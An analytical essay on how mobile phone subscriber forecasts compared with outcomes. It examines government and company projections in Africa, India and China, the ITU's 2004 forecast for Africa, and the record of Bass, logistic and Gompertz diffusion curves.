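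China's five-year plan for 2001 to 2005 projected 260 million mobile users by its end, according to CERNET's *China Witnesses Robust Expansion in Mobile Phone Users* (2001). UPI's *Briefs* (2005) reported 383 million by October 2005, about 1.5 times the projection. The planners would have come closer by assuming that growth would continue at its 2000 pace of about 3.5 million users a month, which would have brought the total to almost 300 million after five years. Growth at the 2001 pace of 5 million a month would have given about 376 million in October 2005, close to the actual figure.

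### How reliable the company figures are

The two most striking ratios, for Vodacom and Safaricom, depend on what executives said after their companies had succeeded. A low starting forecast makes the success look greater, and none of the accounts quotes the plan itself. Vodacom's figure was at least in print by June 1995, when the company was a year old. A Vodacom press release repeated it in 2000, but Joffe was the spokesperson both times, so the release isn't independent confirmation.

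Bidding for licences could have pushed forecasts up or down. In its April 1993 bid, Vodacom promised 22,000 community telephones within six years, enough to serve a million people. Given a promise that large, the 250,000 figure was probably either an honest estimate or a cautious one for lenders. But bidders also need high revenue forecasts to justify high fees, and the forecasts of India's cellular licensees were too high.

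Failed operators also get less coverage. Journalists interview the head of Safaricom about beating the plan, but few interview the losing bidders or the companies that ran out of money. The Indian failures are on record only because the government had to explain why its policy wasn't working. An investor who correctly predicted the number of phones could still have lost money. Even in Bangladesh, where the number of subscribers far exceeded the forecasts, Grameenphone was the only one of six operators making a profit in 2011, according to the Asian Development Bank.

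Grameenphone's forecast comes from its lender's files, and it offers some support for the forecasts recalled at Vodacom and Safaricom. Vodacom exceeded its forecast by a factor of 39 over ten years, Safaricom by 7.5 over five and Grameenphone by 8.2 over five, so the three companies outgrew their forecasts by about 45, 50 and 52 per cent a year. By this measure, the recalled forecasts were no less accurate than the documented one. All three companies were market leaders, though, and a forecast for a firm that ends up leading its market will usually look lower than a forecast for the whole market. The longer-range government targets were wrong by much less, about 13 per cent a year for India's 2010 target and 8 per cent for China's 2005 target.

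The two Safaricom forecasts and the first Vodacom forecast in the table are recollections. The rest come from documents or reports made before the outcome was known.

| Forecast | Date made | Outcome | Actual-to-forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodacom, South Africa: 250,000 customers after ten years | 1993/94 | 9.7 million, March 2004 | 39 |
| Vodacom: 10 million customers in 2005 | 2000 | Passed 10 million in 2004 | Above 1 |
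| Safaricom, Kenya: 400,000 customers after five years | 2000 | 3 million, September 2005 | 7.5 |
| Safaricom: 3 million customers in 2020 | 2000 | Reached in September 2005 | 15 years early |
| Grameenphone, Bangladesh: 55,000 subscribers in 1998 | 1998 | 30,000 | 0.5 |
| Grameenphone: 247,000 subscribers in 2001 | 1998 | 471,000 | 1.9 |
| Grameenphone: 2.6 million subscribers in 2008 | 2004 | 21 million | 8.2 |
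| India: 5.2 million new private fixed lines by March 2002 | 1997 | 590,000 | 0.1 |
| India: 7 phones per 100 people by 2005 | 1999 | About 11, December 2005 | 1.6 |
| India: 15 phones per 100 people by 2010 | 1999 | 64 (about 46 counting active SIM cards) | 4.3 (3.1) |
| India: 65 million new phones by March 2007 | 2002 | 81 million by December 2005 | At least 1.2 |
| China Telecom: 40 million mobile customers by end of 2000 | 1998 | 85.3 million, all operators | At most 2.1 |
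| China: 260 million mobile users by 2005 | 2001 | 383 million, October 2005 | 1.5 |

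## The ITU's 2004 forecast for Africa, taken apart

Vodacom, Safaricom and the Indian planners each made a forecast for one company or one country. In May 2004 the ITU made one for all of Africa, and it published enough of its data and reasoning for a reader to see where the forecast went wrong.

The ITU prepared the forecast for its trade fair in Cairo and published it in *African Telecommunication Indicators 2004* (2004). Africa had just under 52 million mobile subscribers at the end of 2003. The ITU gave three figures for 2010: 100 million, 150 million and 200 million. It expected the lowest if current trends continued, and thought Africa could do better if governments cut taxes on phones and allowed more competition. Yoshio Utsumi, then Secretary-General, treated 100 million as the minimum. In his message for the ITU's *Forum Proceedings and Who's Who* (2004), he mentioned the possibility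 of 200 million and asked, "Are we right to be so ambitious?"

Africa ended 2010 with 553 million connections, according to the GSMA's *African Mobile Observatory 2011*. That was 2.8 times the highest figure in the ITU's forecast and 5.5 times the lowest.

### Three growth rates

The three scenarios assume average growth of 10, 16 and 21 per cent a year. Compounded over seven years, these rates multiply a market by 1.95, 2.83 and 3.80. Starting from 51.8 million, the results are 101, 146 and 197 million, which the ITU rounded.

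The table applies each rate evenly and compares the results with the GSMA's counts of active SIM cards. The 2011 figure comes from a GSMA announcement (2011). All totals are in millions.

| End of year | At 10 per cent | At 16 per cent | At 21 per cent | GSMA count | Growth in GSMA count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 53 | 43 per cent |
| 2004 | 57 | 60 | 63 | 83 | 57 per cent |
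| 2005 | 63 | 70 | 76 | 136 | 64 per cent |
| 2006 | 69 | 81 | 92 | 201 | 48 per cent |
| 2007 | 76 | 94 | 111 | 283 | 41 per cent |
| 2008 | 83 | 109 | 134 | 379 | 34 per cent |
| 2009 | 92 | 126 | 163 | 458 | 21 per cent |
| 2010 | 101 | 146 | 197 | 553 | 21 per cent |
| 2011 | | | | 649 | 17 per cent |

Growth averaged about 40 per cent a year from 2003 to 2010, roughly twice the highest rate the ITU had forecast. Even allowing for people with several SIM cards, which the GSMA thought inflated the count by 20 to 40 per cent, the outcome was at least about twice the high scenario.

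The scenarios look even more cautious when expressed as subscribers added each year. Africa added 13.8 million in 2003. At a steady 21 per cent growth rate, it would have added only 10.9 million in 2004 and 13.2 million in 2005, and would not have exceeded its 2003 figure until 2006. At 10 per cent, it would have added 5.2 million in 2004.

Africa in fact had 76 million subscribers at the end of 2004, according to The Communication Initiative's *The Un-wired Continent*, a summary of an article by Vanessa Gray of the ITU. The high scenario reaches that number a year later. (The summary also has Africa adding almost 15 million subscribers in 2004. That can't be squared with the ITU's total for 2003, since the two totals are about 24 million apart.)

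The ITU gave only average growth rates, so it may have expected faster growth at first and slower growth later. On average, the low scenario implies 7 million new subscribers a year, half the number in 2003. The medium scenario implies 13.5 million, about the same as in 2003, so the number of new subscribers each year would stop growing.

The high scenario requires about 21 million new subscribers a year. Yearly additions had been rising by about 1.9 million a year since 2000, and had that continued, Africa would have had about 202 million subscribers in 2010. So the figure Utsumi thought might be too ambitious was a straight-line continuation of the recent trend in yearly additions.

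### Falling growth rates and rising sales

In slides presenting the report, the ITU asked whether growth could be sustained and showed two sets of figures.

| Year | Growth in subscribers | New subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 107 per cent | 8.1 million |
| 2001 | 64 per cent | 10.1 million |
| 2002 | 47 per cent | 12.2 million |
| 2003 | 36 per cent | 13.8 million |

The growth rate is the number of new subscribers in a year divided by the number at the start of that year. Between 2000 and 2003 the starting number rose fivefold, from 7.6 million to 38 million, while yearly additions rose by 70 per cent, so the growth rate fell by two-thirds even though operators were adding more subscribers each year. If a market adds the same number every year, its growth rate keeps falling. At 13.8 million a year, Africa's growth rate would have fallen from 27 per cent in 2004 to 10 per cent in 2010.

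The ITU had good reason to expect slower growth. If the 2000 rate of 107 per cent had continued for ten years, Africa would have had more than 20 billion subscribers in 2010. If the 2003 rate of 36 per cent had continued, it would have had about 446 million, which is closer to the outcome than any of the scenarios. But nobody could have known in 2004 that holding the 2003 rate constant would work so well. The ITU's mistake was to expect the rate to drop at once to 21 per cent or less. By the GSMA's count, it did not fall to 21 per cent until 2009, when the market was almost nine times as large as in 2003.

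Before that it went up. The rebound of 2004 and 2005 was another case of the "double peak" that Kelly, a contributor to the 2004 report, had described in 1996.

As in Hong Kong a decade earlier, part of the dip came from a shortage of capacity. In late 2002 all the mobile operators in Nigeria, most of them newly licensed, stopped selling prepaid packages for about six months because their networks were overloaded. People queued for the packages when they were available, and others resold them at higher prices. This appeared in the statistics as slower growth. Nigeria then went from 3.35 million subscribers at the end of 2003 to 9.39 million a year later, according to BuddeComm's *2008 African* (2008). That increase was at least a fifth of Africa's total for 2004.

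### The affordability calculation

The ITU also worried about affordability. The average African subscriber spent $27 a month, or $324 a year, while the World Bank put African GDP per head at $450 in 2002. On those figures, a subscriber was spending 72 per cent of an average income on a phone.

The ITU found that hard to believe. It concluded that this kind of analysis was "not of much help in explaining demand", partly because official statistics missed a lot of income and averages hid large differences between people.

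The two averages also describe different groups. The $27 is the average for subscribers, who were 6 in every 100 Africans, and it covers only the 13 countries where operators published the figure. The $450 averages over the whole population, but it probably leaves out North Africa, since the ITU's own table gives $660 for the whole continent.

Nigeria shows how little the comparison means. Subscribers there spent about $55 a month, or $660 a year, while GDP per head was $409. By this reasoning, hardly any Nigerians could have afforded a phone, yet the country had been Africa's fastest-growing mobile market for three years.

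Unequal incomes explain much of the puzzle. The ITU noted that in Swaziland a tenth of the population received half the income. In a country with that distribution and an average income of $450, the richest tenth would have $2,250 each, and a phone costing $324 a year would take 14 per cent of that. Everyone else would have $250 on average, less than the phone's annual cost.

The calculation is therefore a fair argument for a ceiling of around 10 subscribers per 100 people if each new customer has to spend $27 a month. The high scenario assumed 20 per 100, so the ITU must have expected average spending to fall.

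The ITU had evidence that spending per customer could fall a long way. Equipment makers had announced networks that could make a profit on $5 a month per customer. Safaricom had begun selling a prepaid card for 100 shillings, or $1.27. In India, operators already earned only $11 a month from the average subscriber, and in South Africa customers with contracts spent more than five times as much as prepaid ones. At $5 a month, a phone would cost $60 a year. That is a lot for someone with a recorded income of $250, but it is possible, especially if some of their income is unrecorded.

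The ITU also found that, among African countries with a GDP per head below $500, income accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in mobile penetration. It saw "little relation" between the two, which is somewhat too strong, because 36 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.6. Still, income left most of the variation among these countries unexplained, so a low income was weak evidence that a country would have few phones.

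Five years later the ITU found that income accounted for 69 per cent of the variation. That comparison included much richer countries, such as Gabon and the Seychelles, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result for the poorest ones.

Studies of single countries gave much higher estimates than income would suggest. Kenya's regulator put the potential market at up to 9.4 million subscribers, about six times the number at the time. One Nigerian operator had raised its estimate from 15 million to 20 million. These estimates were supposed to be upper limits, but Nigeria had 29 million subscribers by the end of 2006, and Kenya had about 12 million by March 2008.

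The ITU cited forecasts from two industry groups for the whole continent at the end of the decade: 143 million from the UMTS Forum and 200 million from the GSM Association. The ITU's high scenario was the same as the GSM Association's forecast, and the actual figure was 2.8 times as high.

The ITU thought that coverage might be a bigger obstacle than income. It estimated that only 60 per cent of Africans lived within range of a mobile signal. But that was about 500 million people, nine out of ten of whom had no subscription. The population already covered was two and a half times the number of subscribers in the ITU's high scenario for 2010. Operators could have reached that number without extending coverage, although they would have needed more capacity in the places they already served.

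### Projections for each country

The same report contains a table of projections for 2005 by country. According to a technical note at the back, the ITU generally took each country's growth rate in 2002 and halved it every year, adjusting the result in some cases, such as when a new operator was about to start.

In Uganda, for example, the number of subscribers rose 38.7 per cent, from 283,520 in 2001 to 393,310 in 2002. Halving that rate each year gives growth of 19.4 per cent in 2003, 9.7 per cent in 2004 and 4.8 per cent in 2005, and so 540,000 subscribers at the end of 2005. But another table in the report shows that Uganda already had 776,000 subscribers in 2003.

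The problem extended beyond Uganda. For 18 of the 48 countries with a projection, the ITU projected fewer subscribers for 2005 than it reported for 2003, although in several cases only slightly fewer. It projected 60,000 for Mali, which had 250,000 in 2003, and 843,000 for Tunisia, which had 1.9 million. The ITU had evidently made the projections from the 2002 data and not revised them when the 2003 data came in.

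The method also limits the total it can forecast, because halving the growth rate every year soon brings growth almost to a stop, whatever the state of the market. Applied to Africa's 36 per cent growth in 2003, the rule gives a total that never rises above about 73 million, a level Africa passed in 2004.

The projections for all countries added up to 65 million subscribers, but Africa had 134.3 million at the end of 2005, according to ITU data in the *Information Economy Report 2007-2008* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. For several large countries, the ITU's *Telecommunication/ICT Markets and Trends in Africa 2007* lists subscribers by operator, which gives a minimum for the national total. Kenya's minimum is the 3 million subscribers that Safaricom reached in September 2005, and Nigeria's total comes from BuddeComm.

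| | Subscribers in 2003 | ITU projection for 2005 | Outcome in 2005 | Actual-to-forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 16.9 million | 17.2 million | 27.8 million (two operators) | At least 1.6 |
| Morocco | 7.3 million | 7.9 million | 8.2 million (one operator) | Above 1 |
| Egypt | 5.8 million | 7.3 million | 12.8 million (two operators) | At least 1.8 |
| Nigeria | 3.1 million | 9.8 million | 18.4 million | 1.9 |
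| Kenya | 1.6 million | 2.5 million | 3 million (one operator) | At least 1.2 |
| Algeria | 1.4 million | 2.4 million | 12.0 million (two operators) | At least 5.0 |
| Africa | 51.4 million | 65.0 million | 134.3 million | 2.1 |

South Africa was the continent's most developed market, and forecasters had the most reason to expect saturation there. The ITU expected it to add about 300,000 subscribers in two years. Vodacom ended 2005 with 17.6 million subscribers in South Africa, more than the ITU had projected for the whole country.

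In percentage terms, the ITU's 2001 forecast was more accurate than its 2004 one. The outcome for 2005 was 1.4 times the 98 million it forecast in 2001, compared with 2.1 times its 2004 projection. By 2004 the ITU had three more years of data, but those years included the dip in growth.

### Forecasts made after 2004

By early 2006 the ITU's forecast was clearly too low, and newer forecasts started from a bigger market. Portio Research, a market research firm, expected Africa to grow from 113.55 million subscribers at the end of 2005 to 378 million by 2011, according to *Mobile industry key to Africa's future* (2006). The GSMA counted 379 million at the end of 2008, three years early. By late 2011 there were 649 million, 1.7 times Portio's forecast.

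Nearly a third of that error came from the starting point. Gray told the reporter that 113.55 million was a modest estimate, and the ITU's later count for 2005 was 18 per cent higher. The rest came from the growth rate, which Portio put at 22 per cent a year, but which averaged 30 per cent from the ITU's 2005 total to the end of 2011.

Portio had also assumed that subscriber gains would fall suddenly. Its low count for 2005 was still more than 37 million above the ITU's 2004 total of 76 million, but its forecast of 22 per cent growth implied a gain of only 25 million in 2006. Africa actually gained more than 60 million.

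*African Mobile Market to Experience More than 13 Growth*, an announcement by another research firm, RNCOS, was even more cautious. It forecast growth of about 13.4 per cent a year from 2007 to 2011, but the actual rate was about 23 per cent.

One-year forecasts were much more accurate. In its 2007 report the ITU counted 198 million subscribers at the end of 2006 and expected more than 278 million a year later, an increase of 40 per cent. The GSMA's count for the end of 2007 was 283 million. The ITU had assumed that growth would continue at close to its recent rate.

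### "Defied all predictions"

In May 2008 the ITU was back in Cairo for another trade fair, with a new report in which it said that mobile growth in Africa had "defied all predictions" (UN News, *Africa fastest growing market in communication technology, says UN*, 2008). Presenting the report, Gray (2008) wrote in *African Telecommunication/ICT Indicators 2008* that Africa had surpassed "even the most optimistic projections". The ITU used the phrase again in the foreword to its *Information Society Statistical Profiles 2009* (2009), this time about the previous five years. Its 2004 forecast covered those years, so its own projections were among those that had failed. The claim is fair for forecasts that looked several years ahead, but not for the ITU's one-year forecast of 2007.

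The 2009 report gives Africa only 246 million subscriptions at the end of 2008, compared with the GSMA's 379 million. UNCTAD counted almost 350 million, according to The Fonecast's *Mobile phone growth in Africa outstripping rest of the world* (2009). Most of the gap between the ITU and the others exists because the ITU counted fewer countries. Its 2004 forecast covered the whole continent, but by 2009 it was using "Africa" for the 43 countries served by its Addis Ababa office, a group that excluded Algeria, Egypt, Libya, Morocco, Sudan and Tunisia. Those six had about 202 million connections in September 2011, a third of the continent's total.

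The 2004 forecast can look much better than it was when scored against the ITU's later tables, because those tables count most of North Africa under the Arab States. For 2010, the ITU estimated 333 million subscriptions in its Africa region, according to mobiForge's *5.3bn mobile subscribers; nearly 1bn with high-speed mobile Web access* (2010), and 282 million in the Arab States. The forecast's high scenario of 200 million seems only 1.7 times too low when compared with the Africa figure alone.

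For a fair comparison, the forecast has to cover the smaller region too. The ITU reported that subscriptions there grew by 47 per cent a year from 2003 to 2008, which implies about 36 million in 2003. At 21 per cent a year, they would have reached about 136 million in 2010. The ITU's estimate for that year was 2.4 times as high, not far from the ratio of 2.8 for the whole continent.

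## Fitted diffusion curves and their record, 1969 to 2015

The ITU's rule of halving a country's growth rate every year was a crude substitute for a diffusion curve. Marketing researchers had better formulas, and by 2004 they had been fitting them to sales data for 35 years. Several researchers later fitted the same formulas to mobile phone subscriptions, so their forecasts can be compared with what happened.

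### The Bass model

Frank Bass, an American marketing professor, published the best-known formula in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). It gives the rate at which people who don't yet have a product adopt it:

adoption rate among non-adopters = p + qF

F is the fraction of eventual adopters who already have the product, so it runs from 0 at launch to 1. Bass called p the coefficient of innovation, which covers people who buy because of advertising or their own interest, whatever others are doing. The coefficient of imitation, q, covers people who buy because earlier buyers have influenced them, so its effect grows with F.

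*The Bass Diffusion Model does not explain diffusion* (Kumar, Shankar and Momaya, 2015) reports that a 1990 review of 213 sets of estimates found average values of 0.03 for p (innovation) and 0.38 for q (imitation). With those values, potential customers buy at a rate of 3 per cent a year at launch. Once half of them have bought, the rest buy at a rate of 22 per cent a year (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5). Imitation accounts for more new purchases than innovation once about 8 per cent have bought.

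The third parameter, m, is the ceiling, the number of people who will ever adopt. Adding up the adopters since launch gives the cumulative number after t years:

N(t) = m × (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

With the average values, N is 4 per cent of m after one year, 33 per cent after five and 81 per cent after ten. Sales peak shortly after six years, when 46 per cent have bought. The curve is S-shaped only if q is larger than p. If p is larger, sales are highest at launch and then fall. Blockbuster films follow that pattern, as Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn note in *The Bass Model*.

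Bass fitted the model to historical data for eleven consumer durables, including electric refrigerators, and reported good predictions of the size and date of the sales peak. Refrigerators suit the model because each household counts as an adopter only once and the number of households limits the market. Mobile phones suit it less well, since a second SIM card counts as another adopter.

### Logistic and Gompertz curves

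If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve, which had failed to fit the "double peak" of the 1990s. Nobody adopts until someone else has, so the curve can't start from zero and the forecaster has to assume a first group of users.

The other common choice is the Gompertz curve. Its growth rate doesn't fall in a straight line as the number of adopters N approaches the ceiling K, as the logistic rate does. It falls with the logarithm of N:

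growth rate = b × ln(K/N)

If the ceiling is 100 phones per 100 people and penetration rises from 1 to 10, the logistic growth rate falls by about a tenth, because most of the market is still untouched, while the Gompertz growth rate halves. A logistic market adds the most customers per year when it is half full, and the second half of its curve mirrors the first. A Gompertz market adds the most when it is about 37 per cent full, and then fills up slowly.

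Neither the logistic nor the Gompertz curve is right for every product. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the spread of hybrid corn among American farmers. In 1980 Dixon found that the Gompertz curve fitted the same data better, according to Kim (2009) in *Income Inequality, Market Potential, and Diffusion of Mobile Telephony*. Researchers therefore often fit several curves and compare them, as Michalakelis, Varoutas and Sphicopoulos (2008) did in *Diffusion models of mobile telephony in Greece*.

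### Why early data do not fix the ceiling

The table shows where three curves lead for a country that starts with 1 phone per 100 people and initial growth of about 50 per cent a year.

| Years later | Logistic, ceiling 30 | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Gompertz, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 37 | 16 |
| 15 | 28 | 82 | 31 |

After two years the curves are too close to tell apart. After five years the two logistic curves differ by 14 per cent, less than the 18 per cent gap between two counts of Africa's subscribers for 2005, and after ten, one is almost double the other. The choice of formula matters as much as the choice of ceiling. For most of the first ten years, the Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100 is below the logistic curve with a ceiling of 30.

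A forecaster can estimate the ceiling with a statistical program that finds the values of m, p and q that best fit the data. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found that the ceiling estimated this way is often close to the number of adopters in the last period of data. They fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations and refitted it as later data came in. On average, for each 10 per cent rise in the number of adopters, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 per cent, the estimate of p rose by about 15 per cent and that of q fell by about 10 per cent. At that rate, the estimated ceiling would rise by about 40 per cent if the number of adopters doubled.

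They then simulated data from a Bass curve with random noise added, so the model was correct by construction. The estimates still drifted by about the same amounts, and they were also biased. In conditions typical of marketing work, the estimated ceiling could be 20 per cent too low, p 20 per cent too low and q 30 per cent too high. The size of the bias depended on how noisy the data were, how few observations there were and how far the market still was from its ceiling. A short series doesn't contain enough information to estimate all three parameters reliably at once. When they made the model more flexible by adding parameters for six innovations, the drift got larger.

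Bemmaor and Lee (2002) found in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* that the drift can go in opposite directions, depending on how lopsided the diffusion curve is.

A bias of 20 per cent is far too small to explain misses like the ITU's in Africa. The true ceiling was fixed in the simulations, so all the error came from estimating it, but the ceiling for mobile phones was probably also rising as service became cheaper.

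### Adding prices and new generations

The basic Bass model contains no prices. Bass, Krishnan and Jain (1994), in *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables*, added them in what they called the generalised Bass model. It multiplies the adoption rate by a term x for the seller's current effort:

adoption rate among non-adopters = (p + qF) × x

When price and advertising stay the same, x is 1, and it rises when the price falls or advertising increases. Suppose each 1 per cent cut in price speeds up adoption by 2 per cent, and the price falls by 10 per cent every year. Then x is 1.2 every year, which gives an ordinary Bass curve with p and q both 20 per cent higher. The plain model can therefore fit well without price data, as long as the price has been falling steadily. Anyone who extends the fitted curve is then assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the price will keep falling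 at the same rate.

In this version a price cut brings purchases forward but doesn't change m. That assumption is reasonable for a household that would have bought a colour television sooner or later, but not for someone with a recorded income of $250 a year, for whom the price decides whether a phone is affordable at all.

Prices and incomes can produce an S-curve without any imitation. If incomes follow a bell curve and the price falls steadily, the product becomes affordable first to a few rich people, then to the large group in the middle, and finally to the poorest. Imitation would produce an S-curve too, but a good fit doesn't prove that people were copying their neighbours, a point Kumar and colleagues also make.

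Researchers have also built models in which the ceiling depends on prices or incomes, with mixed results. In one comparison that Kim reviews, Islam and Meade (1996) forecast the number of business telephones in Britain. Their forecasts were not significantly better when the ceiling varied with economic conditions than when it was fixed.

A second extension, which Norton and Bass published in 1987, deals with successive generations of a technology. Each generation has its own Bass curve, and the newer one takes customers from the older one while also attracting people who never wanted the old product:

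users of generation 1 = m₁F₁ × (1 − F₂)

users of generation 2 = F₂ × (m₂ + m₁F₁)

Here F₂ is zero until the second generation goes on sale, and m₂ is the number of new customers that only the second generation can attract. The model suits the change from analogue to digital mobile phones well. But a forecaster in 1990 would have needed to know m₂ for digital phones before anyone had sold one, and m₂ turned out to be nearly the whole market. According to Kim, analogue phones had reached on average fewer than 5 per cent of people in developed countries by the mid-1990s.

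### Singh's curves for India

The clearest test of fitted curves comes from India. Sanjay Singh, of the Indian Institute of Management in Lucknow, began with the total number of fixed and mobile telephones in *Projecting Teledensity in India using Logistic and Gompertz Curve Models* (2007). He used sixteen years of data, ending in 2005-06, when India had 12.7 telephones per 100 people.

Singh assumed a ceiling for each curve instead of estimating it from the data. Judging from rich countries, Singh thought the ceiling could be anywhere between 100 and 160 telephones per 100 people, and fitted a logistic and a Gompertz curve for each of seven ceilings in that range. Both formulas had an extra term that allowed growth to speed up over time. The logistic curves fitted better than the Gompertz curves, and the seven logistic curves fitted almost equally well, with average errors over the sixteen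 years of between 2.09 and 2.16 per cent. The ceiling of 150 fitted best, but only trivially.

The ceiling made little difference to a five-year forecast. The seven logistic curves gave between 40 and 44 telephones per 100 people in 2010-11. The ceiling mattered much more for 2015-16, when Singh's published formulas give about 81 per 100 with the lowest ceiling and about 112 with the highest.

India had 70.9 telephones per 100 people at the end of March 2011, according to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) in *Highlights of Telecom Subscription Data as on 31st March 2011* (2011). None of the seven ceilings was close to that figure. The curves were too low because growth was faster than they implied, and a higher ceiling would have closed little of the gap.

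In *The diffusion of mobile phones in India* (2008), Singh fitted S-curves to mobile phones alone and forecast growth from 90 million subscribers in 2005-06 to 433 million in 2010-11 and nearly 900 million in 2015-16. TRAI counted 811.6 million in March 2011, 1.9 times the forecast for 2010-11. The forecast implied average growth of 37 per cent a year from 2005-06 to 2010-11, but actual growth was 55 per cent.

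Only 574 million of those SIM cards were active, meaning they were switched on and within range of the network on the busiest day of the month. That was 1.3 times the forecast. Singh started from registered subscriptions, so the ratio of 1.9 compares like with like, but it probably overstates the error if idle cards had become more common since 2006. Cities had 150 mobile subscriptions for every 100 people.

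### Informa's forecast for India

Professional analysts made forecasts over a much shorter period and had later data. In October 2008 the research firm Informa forecast that India would have 500 million mobile subscriptions by the end of September 2010 (Mobile Marketing Magazine, *Indian Mobile Subs To Hit 500 million by 2010, Says Informa*, 2008). India had taken 13 years to reach its first 250 million, and Informa expected the next 250 million to take 30 months.

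India had added just over 50 million subscriptions in the first half of 2008, or a little more than 8 million a month. Thirty months at that pace would add 250 million. Whatever method Informa used, its forecast amounted to a straight-line continuation of recent sales, much like the ITU's high scenario for Africa.

At the end of September 2010 India had 687.7 million mobile subscriptions, according to TRAI's *Telecom Subscription Data as on 30th September 2010* (2010). That was 1.4 times Informa's forecast. Only 482.9 million were active, slightly fewer than the forecast, but Informa doesn't seem to have meant active subscriptions. Its later figures put India at 508 million at the end of 2009 and 725 million a year later, so by Informa's count the market passed 500 million about nine months early.

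The main reason was that in 2009, after the forecast was made, one of the smaller operators began charging by the second and its rivals followed. India was soon adding 15 million subscriptions a month, according to Kumar and colleagues. A forecaster couldn't have predicted this from sales figures, even with perfect data up to October 2008.

| Forecast | Forecast value | Registered subscriptions | Ratio | Ratio, active SIM cards only |
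|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh: all telephones, March 2011 | 513 million | 846 million | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Singh: mobile phones, March 2011 | 433 million | 812 million | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Informa: mobile phones, September 2010 | 500 million | 688 million | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Informa's error looks smaller than Singh's because its forecast covered less than two years. Measured by registered subscriptions, the market outgrew Informa's forecast by about 18 per cent a year and Singh's mobile forecast by about 13 per cent a year.

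### Ten years ahead

India passed 900 million mobile subscriptions in early 2012, four years earlier than Singh's curve predicted, and had 919 million that March, according to *TRAI releases its performance indicator report for January March 2012 quarter*. Then growth stopped. In 2012 the Supreme Court cancelled licences that officials had sold corruptly in 2008, and the number of subscriptions fell for the first time. At the end of 2014 India had 924 million, only about 3 per cent above Singh's forecast for March 2016.

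The ten-year forecast was close, but the five-year forecast from the same curve was wrong by a factor of almost two. The ten-year forecast would have been little help to an operator, which had to build a network for 812 million subscriptions in 2011 and couldn't have learned that from a correct figure for 2016.

Singh's ten-year forecast for all telephones in India was too high. Singh expected 1,346 million in 2015-16, and a later version, *Modelling and Forecasting the Diffusion of Telephones in India* (2008), raised this to 1,361 million. At the end of 2014 India had roughly 950 million. It would have needed to add about 400 million in fifteen months to reach Singh's figure, and it had never added more than about 217 million in a year.

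The two sets of forecasts also contradict each other. If nearly 900 million of India's forecast 1,361 million telephones in 2015-16 were mobile, about 460 million would have been fixed lines. India had 50 million fixed lines in 2006, and the number was falling. Curves fitted separately to a total and to its largest part can be inconsistent. The curve for all telephones fitted past data better, with an average error of about 2 per cent over sixteen years, but that did not prevent the contradiction.

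### How the Indian ceiling moved

Singh assumed a range of ceilings, but the Indian data also show what a forecaster would have predicted by estimating the ceiling from the counts. Kumar and colleagues print Informa's count for the end of each year from 1995 to 2014, and three equally spaced counts determine a logistic curve exactly. The table gives the curve through each set of three counts and its value for the end of 2010, when the actual count was 725 million.

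| Counts used | Ceiling | Value for end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 2001, 2003, 2005 | 176 million | 172 million |
| 2002, 2004, 2006 | 253 million | 245 million |
| 2003, 2005, 2007 | 1,052 million | 648 million |
| 2004, 2006, 2008 | 881 million | 584 million |
| 2005, 2007, 2009 | 1,213 million | 685 million |

No logistic curve fits India's data through 2003 or 2004, because growth was still speeding up. A curve fitted to data through 2005 gives a ceiling of 176 million, which India passed during 2007. Adding two more years of data makes the estimated ceiling six times as high. Growth had slowed to 65 per cent in 2005 and then rebounded to 77 per cent in 2006, so the growth rate again had two peaks.

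Researchers normally use every year of data, which would smooth out some of these jumps, but the exercise still shows how much a forecast depends on when the curve is drawn. The curve through 2003, 2005 and 2007 gave 493 million for the end of 2009, when the count was 508 million, and 996 million for the end of 2014, when the count was 924 million. A forecaster who drew it at the end of 2007 would have done better than Informa did ten months later. A forecaster who drew the same kind of curve two years earlier would have been wrong by a factor of four, and could not have seen the error in the 2005 data.

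### Tests in many countries

Most studies of diffusion curves report how well a curve fits existing data. Kumar and colleagues looked at how stable the fit is. They fitted the Bass model to GSM subscriptions in six countries, using data up to the year when subscriptions peaked, and then fitted it again without the last year.

Leaving out one year raised p by 48 per cent and the ceiling by 16 per cent in the United States. It raised p by 20 per cent in Russia and lowered it by 28 per cent in Germany. In India, China and Brazil no parameter changed by more than 3 per cent. Kumar and colleagues argue that a whole society's response to advertising can't change by half in a year, so p can't measure it.

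That is a fair objection to reading p as a fact about American consumers, but it matters less when the model is used for forecasting. The American p was below 0.0001, so small that the change moved the predicted peak in new subscriptions by only about nine months. The shift in the ceiling matters more. The test was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because the data ran right up to the peak. Forecasters have to make their predictions long before then, when the ceiling is much harder to estimate.

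Kim fitted the Bass, logistic and Gompertz models to mobile penetration in 160 countries, using data from 1980 to 2005 or 2006, to study how income inequality affected the spread of phones. The first step, estimating each country's ceiling, often failed.

The logistic model gave usable estimates for 113 countries and the Gompertz model for 80. The Bass model gave usable estimates for fewer than half, often because p or q fell outside the plausible range. Many of the usable ceilings were also very uncertain. For the logistic model, the 95 per cent confidence interval was on average 87 per cent as wide as the ceiling, and for the Gompertz model it was more than twice as wide. A country with an estimated logistic ceiling of 100 phones per 100 people might have had a true ceiling anywhere from roughly 57 to 143.

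Kim then dropped the countries with the widest intervals and those with missing data, which left 49 for the logistic model, 34 for the Gompertz and 30 for the Bass.

| Model | Countries kept | Countries already above their estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 49 | 21 |
| Gompertz | 34 | 9 |
| Bass | 30 | 6 |

Even among the countries with the most precise estimates, the logistic ceiling was already too low in more than two out of five. Portugal's ceiling was 111.5 subscriptions per 100 people, but the country had 116 in 2006. The logistic model fitted the most countries and gave the lowest ceilings.

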